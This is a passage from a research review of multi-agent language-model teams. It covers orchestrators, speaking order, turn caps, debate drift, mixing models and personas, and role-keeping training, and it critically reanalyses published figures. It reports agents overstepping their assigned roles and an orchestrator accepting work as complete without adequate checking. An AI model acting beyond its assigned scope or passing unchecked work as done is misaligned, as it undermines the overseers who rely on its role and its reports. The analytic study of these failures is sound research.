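None of these studies measured how much information summaries lose, either. A better experiment would separate the loss of information from the loss of a colleague's wording by giving an agent the same history in three forms:

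| Version of colleagues' messages | Facts | Original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | All | Yes |
| Full rewrite in plain, neutral sentences | All | No |
| Short summary in the same neutral style | Some | No |

If agents kept their roles and voices better with the full rewrite than with the original messages, the benefit would come from removing their colleagues' wording. Any further change with the short summary would come from having less information or less text. The researchers could hide 20 relevant facts in the history, such as the rule about sale items, and count how many the agent used correctly. They could measure role-keeping by how often agents overstepped, and voice by whether a classifier could identify each message's author.

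The full rewrite could also partly isolate the agents in a negotiation, where each side has to know what the other said. A program could reduce the hotel's message to "Offer: $160 a night, Wi-Fi and late checkout included" before the customer agent reads it. The customer agent would then have no welcoming phrases to copy, but it might also miss signs that the hotel was willing to lower its price.

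## Orchestrators, speaking order and turn limits

An orchestrator decides which agent works next and when the team stops. This could protect roles, because an agent that acts only on request has fewer chances to take over another agent's work. However, the main studies of orchestrators measure whether the team finishes its task, not whether the agents keep to their roles.

### How Magentic-One's orchestrator works

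*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs four other agents. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which has no language model, runs them. The experiments used GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are now old, but later systems have built on the design, including the one in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025).

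One test question asks which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The orchestrator starts by writing a task ledger, which might look like this:

| Part of the task ledger | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Given facts | The answer must be two city names in alphabetical order |
| Facts to look up | Each president's birthplace and its longitude |
| Facts to derive | Which two cities are farthest apart |
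| Educated guesses | Honolulu is probably the westernmost |
| Plan | WebSurfer finds the birthplaces, Coder writes a program to compare them, and ComputerTerminal runs it |

Before each step, the orchestrator also fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should speak next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

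The orchestrator adds one to a counter whenever it finds a loop or a lack of progress. Once the count exceeds two, the orchestrator reviews what went wrong and what the team has learned, then revises its list of facts and its plan. The program clears every agent's context, and the team starts again. Work ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete or the team reaches a limit on time or attempts.

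Parts of this design could also help agents stay in role. Each agent gets a new instruction at every step, similar to the behaviour-specific instructions in the simulated-student experiment. Clearing the contexts removes off-role replies that an agent might otherwise continue.

To test the ledgers, Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose the next speaker. On the 165 public questions of GAIA, a test of web research, file reading and reasoning, performance fell by 31%. This must be a relative drop, because the full team with GPT-4o solved only about 32% of GAIA's separate test questions. The simpler orchestrator still chose speakers, so the loss came from removing the rest, including the plan, progress checks and explicit instructions. The experiment removed them all at once, so it can't show which mattered.

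### Choosing the next speaker

Developers can fix the speaking order in advance, let a model choose each speaker, or let the agents decide among themselves:

| Who sets the order | Example | Main risk for roles |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The reviewer always speaks after the programmer | An agent with nothing to add may fill its turn with a colleague's work |
| An orchestrator | A model reads the conversation and names the next agent | The orchestrator may give an agent someone else's job |
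| The agents | The programmer passes the work to any colleague it chooses | Nobody checks that the work suits the colleague's role |

Current frameworks support all of these. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, Amazon's Strands offers workflow graphs, agents that other agents call as tools, and "swarms", which correspond roughly to the three rows. Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service includes workflow agents, which follow a sequence the developer declares. The fixed procedure in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) can shuffle the speaking order within each discussion group, and the program tells each agent who has already spoken.

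Models seem to be good at following whose turn it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) found that language models outperformed people at predicting the next speaker in recorded meetings. But an orchestrator has to choose who should speak, and the most likely speaker may be the wrong choice. For example, if a programmer tends to answer questions meant for the reviewer, an accurate prediction would be the programmer, even though the orchestrator should call on the reviewer.

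### Central and decentralised teams on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the centralised team, an orchestrator assigned subtasks and combined the results, and the other agents didn't talk to each other. In the decentralised team, agents debated until they agreed. All the designs had the same tools and the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

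The table gives average success rates on five of the six task sets:

| Task | Single agent | Central team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks, the central team scored 27.8% and the single agent 34.4%. Across all six, the central team averaged about 44% and the single agent about 45.5%, so the orchestrator's large gain in finance did not make up for its losses elsewhere.

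The finance tasks divided easily, with one agent reading company filings while another followed the news, but the Minecraft tasks didn't. To craft an item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. In the central team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. The agents kept to separate jobs, but two of the jobs were unnecessary. A team can therefore keep to its roles perfectly and still do worse than one agent.

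The equal token budgets also put teams at a disadvantage. The central team averaged 27.7 turns and the single agent 7.2, which leaves about 170 tokens per turn for the team and 670 for the single agent. This may help explain why the central team gained almost nothing in web research here, whereas Anthropic's team of research agents used far more tokens than a single agent and greatly outperformed it.

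In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's forecasting experiment, every design had the same information but could use as many tokens as it needed. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and an 80% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.04.

| Design | Brier score | Cost per question |
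|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of three agents | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The orchestrated team cost three times as much as the independent agents and was no more accurate. No design beat the market's prices, which scored 0.152. With web search switched off, the specialists had little separate information to contribute, so dividing the work offered less benefit than in the finance tasks.

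### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew to 17.2 times the single-agent level in teams of independent agents, 7.8 times in decentralised teams and 4.4 times in centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The independent team was also easy to beat, because its final step joined the agents' outputs without checking them. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error growth no longer significantly predicted performance.

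*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. Errors quickly reached almost everyone in teams built around a hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. The paper models the early spread as

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \big((1-\delta)I + \beta A\big)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

The vector $\mathbf{s}(t)$ gives each agent's probability of holding the error at step $t$, and the matrix $A$ records which agents exchange messages. The error passes along each connection at rate $\beta$, and agents drop it at rate $\delta$. The error spreads if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$, where $\rho(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$, which rises as connections become denser.

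$\rho(A)$ is 2 for an orchestrator connected to four agents and 4 for five agents who all talk to each other. If errors passed along every connection at the same rate, the decentralised team would be more vulnerable. But errors spread faster through hubs, which suggests that agents accept an orchestrator's claims more readily than a colleague's.

The two studies are compatible if an orchestrator catches many of the other agents' errors but passes its own errors on to all of them. Confusion about roles could spread in the same way. A programmer who starts reviewing code affects one part of the work, but an orchestrator that is mistaken about who does what can misdirect the whole team.

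### Evidence about roles

None of these comparisons measured role adherence directly. The closest figure is Kim and colleagues' rate of coordination failures, which include misread messages and conflicts over who does which task. It was 1.8% in central teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where agents took instructions from an orchestrator and also talked to each other. Two sources of direction may be more confusing than either alone. But an agent that does another agent's job may cause no conflict, so this measure would miss many cases of agents overstepping their roles.

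Fourney and colleagues also removed single agents from Magentic-One to see how much each contributed. Performance fell by 21% to 39%, and the remaining agents sometimes improvised. With no Coder or ComputerTerminal, for example, FileSurfer read a program and worked out what it would print. This is resourceful if only finished tasks count, but under a measure of role adherence, FileSurfer was doing another agent's job. It was hardly overstepping, though, if the orchestrator had asked it to do this.

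Fourney and colleagues argue for dividing a team of agents by tools, as Magentic-One does, instead of by job titles such as "researcher" and "analyst". A researcher and an analyst might both need a browser, so their work can easily overlap. In Magentic-One, only the WebSurfer agent can open a web page. Fourney and colleagues did not test the two approaches against each other.

A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks under each kind of speaking order and count oversteps per turn. Counting them per run would be unfair to designs that take more turns, because agents in them have more chances to overstep. In Kim and colleagues' study, the central team took nearly four times as many turns as the single agent.

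### When the orchestrator is the problem

An orchestrator is usually a language model, so it can also lose its role. The lead agent in a Claude Code team sometimes starts doing the tasks itself. Magentic-One's orchestrator can't do this as easily because it has no browser and can't run code, but it writes the final answer and may resort to one of its educated guesses.

An orchestrator can also miss the problems it is supposed to detect. In Magentic-One's logs, the most common fault was repeating actions that weren't working, even though the orchestrator checked at every step whether the team was in a loop. The next most common was accepting work as complete without enough checking. GPT-4o labeled the faults, so this ranking is only a rough guide.

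An orchestrator can itself cause an agent to overstep its role. If it tells a reviewer to fix a bug, the reviewer has to either disobey the orchestrator or step outside its role. A program can catch some of these mistakes if the orchestrator records its assignments in fixed fields. For example, the task ledger in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) gives every item an ID, a task, an owner and a status, and software checks that every unfinished item has an owner. A developer could add a list of the tasks each role may own and have the software reject any other assignment.

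An orchestrator may make agents' voices less distinct, because every agent keeps reading its writing and replying to it. *AgentX* (2025) describes a version of Magentic-One in which all the agents receive the orchestrator's list of facts and its plan. Agents that repeatedly write status reports for the same reader may well start to sound alike, and if the orchestrator writes the final answer, the user sees only its voice anyway. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted that an orchestrator would make its specialists' contributions more uniform, but they measured forecasts, not writing.

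This hardly matters in financial analysis. In a simulated conversation between several characters, however, the orchestrator should probably not write anything the characters will read. It could choose the next speaker and leave the characters' messages unedited.

### Hard caps and stopping detectors

The simplest way to end a conversation is a hard cap on the number of turns. Luo and Laban allow 25 turns per agent in SPASM's dialogues, or 50 messages in all. A cap prevents endless conversations, but it can also end one before the client has finished explaining the problem.

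SPASM therefore also uses a stopping detector, a separate model that looks for a natural ending. After turn $T$, which the developer chooses, it checks the latest $m$ turns and ends the conversation if, for example, the client has said thank you or goodbye. This would prevent the long exchanges of thanks observed in CAMEL. It wouldn't reliably stop a role flip, because a client who has started giving advice may continue without saying goodbye.

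Developers should also check that a cap works. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a safety limit of 12,000 tokens per question and report that no run reached it. But even the design that used the fewest tokens averaged about 15,100 per question, so the limit can't have worked as described.

### What a cap at turn seven would prevent

Echoing began at about turn 7 on average in the buyer and seller experiments, but in some conversations it began by turn 3 or 4. Stopping every conversation at turn 7 would be too late for those conversations. It would also cut off useful work, because the agents often needed the last few turns to settle the details and confirm the booking.

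Suppose 100 negotiations each need ten turns, and the customer echoes in 30 of them, starting by turn 7 in 12 cases and later in 18. Capping negotiations at seven turns would prevent the 18 later cases and reduce the echoing rate from 30% to 12%. If a study reported only that rate, the cap would look successful even though none of the 100 customers would get a room.

Ending the conversation as soon as the work is done would have a much smaller downside. In one hotel conversation, the customer agent welcomed the hotel to its own hotel only after the hotel had confirmed the booking. A program that stopped when the booking went through would have prevented that message without affecting the deal. It would not have stopped the customer agent that echoed the hotel's offer of $160 before agreeing to it.

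For longer tasks, a developer could replace the agent instead of ending the conversation. At turn 6, for example, a new copy of the customer agent could take over with the original instructions and a neutral summary of the offers so far, although the summary might omit something the hotel had promised. Magentic-One similarly clears contexts when it replans.

### Debates that get worse with more rounds

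A longer conversation can damage the work even when every agent stays in role. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) call this "problem drift" in *Stay Focused*. Three agents with different expert personas debated each question for seven rounds. In each round, every agent wrote one message, and then the agents voted on an answer. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the correct one. If $M$ is the score and $\hat{y}^{(r)}$ the team's answer after round $r$, the change in that round is

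$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M(\hat{y}^{(r)}, y) - M(\hat{y}^{(r-1)}, y)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. A debate has problem drift if these changes add up to less than zero over a series of rounds. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then rises to 0.8, the total is −0.1.

| Type of task | Debates with drift at some point |
|---|---|
| Summarising, paraphrasing and translating | 75–89% |
| Following detailed instructions | 21% |
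| Reasoning and knowledge questions | 7–16% |

Drift rates are high for writing tasks partly because of how the tasks are scored. A summary's score can fall slightly when an agent merely rewords it, whereas a multiple-choice score falls only when the answer changes from right to wrong. Some of the debates that drifted recovered later, with the share ranging from 9% in translation to 45% in ethics questions.

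On all ten tasks, the final answer was worse than the first-round answer in more debates than it was better. In 99% of debates, the agents first agreed within two rounds. Stopping at the first agreement would avoid most of the losses, but it would also lose the gains in the 4% to 38% of debates that improved.

Eight experts then read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and marked what had gone wrong, sometimes choosing several labels. They found a lack of progress in 35%, poor feedback in 26% and a lack of clarity in 25%. Agents that had already agreed often kept suggesting small changes, some of which made the answer worse. In 17% of the excerpts, the experts found none of the listed problems. They read only the round in which the answer got worse and the one before it, so they could have missed earlier causes. None of the labels covers an agent losing its role, and an agent can give poor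 feedback while staying in its expert persona.

Becker and colleagues also added a fourth agent that advises the team when the answer gets worse. They report that it mitigated 31% of drift cases, but in their detailed results for one set of exam questions, the number of drifting debates fell by only 19%, from 49.0 to 39.7. Generating the bad round again reduced it by 27%. In this test, the program used the correct answers to decide when to step in, which it couldn't do in ordinary use.

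When the correct answers aren't available, an LLM judge has to detect the drift. The researchers' judge caught 57% of cases, but only 15% of the cases it flagged were real drift. With this judge and the advising agent, teams running on a smaller Qwen model lost 0.08 percentage points of accuracy over the debate instead of 3.66. They ended up only about as accurate as they had been after the first round, while using several times as much compute.

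### Checking for progress

A progress check, such as Magentic-One's stall counter, ends or redirects a conversation when the work stops improving, regardless of how many turns it has taken. It is hard to find a reliable sign of progress that a program can check.

*Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026) examines 12 pairs of designer and programmer agents that tried to write a Fibonacci game in C. Staron, one of the researchers, reports in a summary titled *What are you talking about* (2026) that several pairs started with a correct solution, then moved on to other topics and never returned to it. Staron recommends monitoring conversations for repetition, changes of topic and unstable roles, and ending them early when these problems appear.

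Repetition alone would have been a poor signal for stopping a conversation. In several pairs, the programmer copied the designer's text word for word, which suggests that it had stopped doing its own job. But the only pair that reached a correct solution and kept it also repeated itself heavily, by the paper's text-overlap measure.

Running the code would be a more reliable way to decide when to stop. If the program had tested each version of the game and stopped at the first one that passed, the pairs that began with a correct solution could have kept it. A program can similarly check whether a hotel booking went through and at what price. A simulated conversation with a troubled client has no such test, so its developer still has to rely on a turn cap or a stopping detector.

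## Giving agents different models or different personas

Developers can try to make agents different from the start by running them on different models or by giving copies of one model contrasting personas. Each model has its own habits from training, so two different models should take longer to become alike than two copies of one model. Copies with different personas still have the same trained habits, which the persona descriptions in their prompts have to override.

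### Mixed pairs and echoing

In the nine pairings that Luo and Laban tested with ordinary shared histories, people found echoing in 19% to 82% of conversations when one model played both parts, and in 9% to 63% when two models did. Grouping the results by the client's model shows how much mixing helped:

| Client's model | Listener on the same model | Average for listeners on the other two models |
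|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 18% |
| Qwen-Plus | 19% | 21% |
| Average | 47% | 33% |

Within each column, every model plays each part equally often, so the averages can be compared fairly. Mixing models lowered echoing by about 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly ±8 points if the conversations were independent.

The client's model made a much larger difference. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the rate was 82%. Switching the listener to Qwen-Plus lowered it to 57%, while switching the client instead lowered it to 9%. Both changes produce a mixed pair, so which agent the developer changes matters more than whether the two models differ.

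Even the 14-point improvement from mixing may depend on a labelling error, because the ordinary version probably gave the client a history with reversed labels. When the histories were relabelled, annotators found no echoing in any pairing, so mixing could not reduce it further.

Mixing models also doesn't prevent echoing, even when the labels are right. In the customer and seller experiments of Shekkizhar and colleagues, no seller ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash, so every customer agent on that model talked to a seller on a different model. Those customers still echoed in about two-thirds of their conversations.

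### How the listener's model affects the client

Luo and Laban also used the embeddings from their persona retrieval test to calculate a silhouette score, which shows how closely conversations with the same persona resemble each other. If $a$ is a conversation's average distance from others with the same persona, and $b$ its average distance from those of the nearest other persona, the score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

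A conversation with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$ scores 0.75. Averages near 1 mean each persona forms a tight, separate cluster, and averages near 0 mean the clusters overlap.

| Client's model | Listener on GPT-4o-mini | Listener on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Listener on Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The table doesn't support Luo and Laban's conclusion that same-model pairs give tighter clusters. It fits much better with their other conclusion, that the listener's model has the most influence. A GPT-4o-mini listener gives the highest score for every client, so the same-model pair scores highest only when the client also runs on GPT-4o-mini. On average, same-model pairs score 0.48 and mixed pairs 0.44.

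A client's words depend heavily on who is listening, even when its persona and model stay the same. A high score isn't always desirable. If a listener asks every client the same few questions, ten conversations with one persona will be nearly identical, so they will form a tight cluster but add little variety to a data set. Like the retrieval results, the scores are weak evidence about voice.

### How far two models move towards each other

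The 20-turn debates run by Ko and Geiping give a better idea of what happens to each model's manner. The researchers first had each model debate a copy of itself. By the last message, each model had settled into its own region of the embedding space. They then measured how much of the gap between two models closed when the models debated each other. Let $d_{\text{apart}}$ be the distance between the models' last messages when each debates its own copy, and $d_{\text{together}}$ the distance when they debate each other. The contraction is

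$$C = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{together}}}{d_{\text{apart}}}$$

The gap between the two models shrank by an average of 23.6% across 17 pairings. It shrank by 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano and by 52.7% for GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart. Some of the shrinkage may come from agreement about the topic, because the embeddings capture content as well as style.

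The two models in a pair rarely move equally. Ko and Geiping measure each model's "partnerward pull", which is 0 if the model ends where it would when paired with a copy of itself and 1 if it moves all the way to its partner's usual position. The pull averaged 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku. In a team with both, users would probably notice Claude Haiku's habits in GPT-4.1 nano's messages more than the reverse.

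These values are probably too high for every model. If a model's last message to its own copy is unusual by chance, its message in another debate will tend to be more typical, and the calculation counts part of that change as movement towards the partner. The ranking of the models is therefore more credible than the values. The contraction figures don't have this problem.

A judge model also scored the messages for habits such as flattery. Models flattered more when they debated Gemini Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when they debated copies of themselves. Adding a different model can therefore give the whole team a new shared habit.

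### Do different models write alike?

Mixing models would achieve little if they already wrote alike, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that they largely do. In its main example, 25 models each answered the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times. The answers appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The paper also takes the 50 most similar answers to each of many open-ended prompts and counts the models that wrote them. On average, the 50 answers came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct answers.

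Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and a weaver in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer comparisons also appeared, such as a train and a glacier. In a set of answers from the original researchers, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in 3.3%. So the models do favour one idea, but the description of two clusters is wrong. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

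Schaeffer and colleagues also criticize the similarity measure. *Artificial Hivemind* treats a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and uses answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11, as its comparison. But two answers to the same prompt will share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. For such pairs, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% above 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the *Artificial Hivemind* data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither study collected answers from people, so it is unclear whether they would also tend to compare time to a river.

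These studies measure ideas more than voice. In the newer set, 132 answers listed several metaphors instead of giving one, and most of those came from five of the 15 models. A reader would notice that difference even if every list included a river metaphor. The separate regions in the debates also suggest that models have recognisable habits. Running agents on different models is therefore more likely to vary how they present an idea than which idea they choose.

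### Mixed teams and their strongest member

Claims that teams of different models answer more accurately go back at least to *ReConcile* (2023), in which Chen, Saha and Bansal had such a team hold a round-table discussion to reach a consensus. *X-MAS* (2025) tested 27 models on five functions that agents perform in teams, across five subject areas. It used the results to convert four existing team designs from one model to several, and reported consistent gains.

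A team built this way may do better because its members differ, or simply because it includes stronger models. Comparing it with a team that uses only the strongest model helps to separate the two explanations. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) makes this comparison for teams that debate:

| Comparison | Weakest model in every position | Mixed team | Strongest model in every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
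| B | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |

In comparison B, the mixed team scores 16 points above the average of the two single-model teams, but slightly below the better one. A study that used this average as its baseline would report a large benefit from mixing, even though the developer would have done at least as well with the better model alone. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of baseline, comparing a mixture of three small models with the average of the three on their own.

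Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, separated the effects of strength and variety more carefully. They sorted 19 small open models into strong, middle and weak groups and built 80 teams of three, covering every combination of groups. Each team mixed models from different families or generations. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, three middle models 87.0%, and three weak ones 75.6%. Since every team was mixed, mixing can't explain this 18-point range, which follows the strength of the members.

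On knowledge questions, some mixed teams of weak and middle models beat their best member by at least ten points. In those cases, the average gain was 13.5 points when the models debated and 16.4 when they answered separately and voted. Different models make different mistakes, so a vote can cancel some of them out without any discussion.

Copies of one model may also share blind spots. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that, among teams that failed, same-model teams had trouble correcting errors more often than mixed teams but had fewer communication problems.

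### How developers write and sample personas

The simplest way to vary personas is to draw them from a list of job titles, such as the occupations in CAMEL. In SPASM, Luo and Laban assemble each persona from separate fields. The program picks an age from 18 to 65, one of 76 occupations, one of 50 cities and one of 44 reasons for the conversation. It also picks an emotion and its intensity, levels of expressiveness, self-disclosure and assertiveness, and a style of politeness. One model filters out implausible combinations, and another writes short descriptions from the rest.

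The last four fields allow 108 combinations, but the clients may not receive the values meant to vary their voices. The model that writes the persona description is told to leave out speaking style, and in the published pseudocode the client receives only that description. If a persona's politeness style is "blunt", that word may not appear in the client's prompt, even though the client is told to match the persona's tone. Adding more fields won't make agents sound different unless the values reach their prompts.

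This process can also introduce stereotypes. The fields don't include gender, but the description has to state one, so the model writing it must choose. If it makes most nurses women and most engineers men, the data set will repeat that pattern. The filter may also remove realistic personas. Its prompt gives an 18-year-old asking about elderly care as an example of an implausible persona, yet some 18-year-olds look after their grandparents. The paper gives no figures for either effect. Developers can reduce the risk by sampling gender as another field and reading some of the rejected combinations.

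Ferreira and colleagues wrote their personas by hand and then used a formula to choose varied teams. Their main experiments draw on 50 deliberately extreme characters, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, the riddles used in Zen teaching. For each model, they embedded all the descriptions. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the cosine similarities between three personas, the team's variety is the determinant of the similarity matrix:

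$$\det(S) = 1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$$

The similarity matrix of three personas has a determinant of about 0.03 when every pair has a similarity of 0.9, and about 0.78 when every pair has a similarity of 0.3. The formula compares only the persona descriptions, so it can't show whether the agents behave differently after reading them.

### Whether varied personas change the answers

Yang, Qu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect varied agents to do better. They count the independent lines of evidence in a team's messages, which they call effective channels. If there are $K$ channels, and each has a probability $\alpha$ of revealing something the others missed, then in their model the share of the initial uncertainty that remains is at most

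$$(1 - \alpha)^K$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.3, 16 similar agents that amount to only two channels could leave up to 49% of the uncertainty, while four agents that each provide a separate channel would leave at most 24%.

In their experiments on school mathematics problems, giving agents different personas instead of the same one raised the accuracy of voting teams by 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points. For debating teams, the change ranged from −0.8 to +10.3 points. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 126 questions, on which 3.2 points would be only four questions, but nearly all the comparisons favoured varied personas.

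The paper's claim that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 similar ones doesn't hold on these problems when only the personas differ. With voting, two agents with varied personas scored 87.3%, while 16 with uniform personas scored 89.7%.

Ferreira and colleagues seem to contradict even the smaller gains, because personas made their debating teams less accurate. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with debates without personas, averaged over 23 models:

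| Questions | Three nearly identical personas | Three very different personas |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| Academic knowledge | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| Common sense | −7.3 | −4.4 |

The two studies may be compatible. In both, teams with varied personas did better than teams with similar ones. If the uniform teams in the study by Yang, Qu and colleagues all had the same persona, their comparison wouldn't show whether teams without personas would have done even better.

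Ferreira and colleagues conclude that any persona makes small models less accurate, because keeping up a character uses capacity they need for the question. The drop in accuracy was smaller for more capable models, which fits this explanation. But the conclusion is too broad, because all the personas in these teams came from the extreme set. A "meticulous analyst" may reduce accuracy much less than a Zen master. The drop differed by 21 points between individual personas, and the length of the description explained little of that difference.

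The choice of characters could also explain part of the gap between the two columns. The nearly identical teams were often three evaluators who each cared about a single measure, and that focus may be unhelpful for answering questions even when only one agent has it.

More varied personas also didn't make the agents disagree more often in the first round. The average correlation between a team's persona variety and its disagreement was −0.01. Personas did change accuracy, so they affect more than surface wording. But in terms of the channel theory, very different personas may add no new channels.

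*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) found that personas gave its debate system a small benefit. Removing them lowered accuracy with both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, but by less than removing the component that chooses which other agents each agent reads. The persona test kept that component, so the result may not apply to debates without it.

### Personas in group discussions

None of these accuracy tests checked whether the agents still fitted their personas at the end. Older work suggests that discussion can weaken personas. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study by Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney in which instructions to debate made agents' personas less stable. They also cite Frisch and Giulianelli, who found in 2024 that when GPT-3.5 agents talked, their personality profiles affected how consistent they stayed and how far they adapted their language to each other. Both results come from old models,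 but they suggest that a developer should test each persona in conversation, because personas that start out equally distinct can fade at different rates.

For creative work, developers may care more about the range of ideas than about accuracy. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used models from five families and measured how much ideas varied between separate sessions:

| Method | Idea variety, first task set | Idea variety, second task set | Quality, first task set | Quality, second task set |
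|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 3.41 | 2.89 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Ordinary debate | 3.29 | 2.63 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| Debate with the paper's changes | 3.91 | 3.08 | 84.3 | 84.2 |

Ordinary debate improved the ideas but made them less varied, even though the agents ran on different models. The paper's method assigns each agent a "cognitive lens", a perspective from which to approach the problem, and it restored the variety with little or no loss of quality. The method also includes other changes, so the lenses may not be the only cause.

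### The two techniques on the same budget

Ferreira and colleagues tested both techniques with the same number of model replies. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine replies. For comparison, the same models wrote nine answers and voted, without reading each other's work.

| Type of team | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy with nine votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, three very different personas | 81.9% | 84.8% | −2.9 points |
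| Three different models, no personas | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.0 point |

By this measure, using different models did less harm than using different personas, but neither made debate more accurate than voting. The accuracies in the two rows aren't comparable because the teams used different sets of models, so the difference between −2.9 and −1.0 is only approximate. One model with neither technique scored 84.4% in debate, almost the same as it scored with nine votes.

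Varying the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, had almost no effect. In voting teams, it made a difference of less than half a point at every budget.

Even with equal numbers of replies, debates in single-model teams used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, because each agent reread the other agents' answers in every round. Debates can also fill a model's context, leaving no room for an answer. In a separate comparison, debate first appeared to be 1.84 points worse than voting, but the gap almost vanished after the researchers enlarged the context and reran the affected debates. The same error could affect some older results unfavorable to debate or to one kind of team.

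These findings mostly concern small models. The largest model tested, Llama-4-Scout, did better with varied personas than with nine votes on both academic questions (87% against 83%) and common-sense questions (91% against 89%). This result comes from one model and 100 questions of each type, but it fits the idea that stronger models can keep up a persona without losing accuracy.

The experiment also doesn't show which technique keeps voices apart, because it scored only the answers. A developer could find out by running one long conversation four ways, with one model or two, each with and without contrasting personas. The developer would then measure how well a classifier identifies the author of each message early and late in the conversation. If two models without personas remained easy to tell apart, the developer could avoid personas, which may reduce accuracy. If the voices stayed distinct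 only with personas, lower accuracy might be acceptable in a simulated dialogue, where the way the characters speak is part of the result.

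## Training models to keep their role

Some developers change the model itself, through its weights or its activations, instead of relying on a prompt to override its trained habits. Leins and colleagues point out that many research groups can't afford this, and that it isn't possible with closed models.

### Selecting conversations that stayed in role

Zhou and colleagues trained the two ChatDev agents that did most of the overstepping, the chief executive (CEO) and the chief product officer (CPO). They ran ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on programming tasks to generate many conversations, and kept only those in which both agents stayed in their roles and wrote the decision marker in the correct format (a method called rejection sampling). They then trained the agents to reproduce those conversations.

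Ordinary training of this kind lowers a loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}$, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the next token of an example. The researchers added a second term based on role clarity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{ii}$$

Here $p_{ii}$ is agent $i$'s share for its own role in the role clarity matrix, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. If a programmer's share is 0.95 and a reviewer's is 0.73, the term is about 0.18. It falls to zero as both shares approach 1.

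To save computation, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

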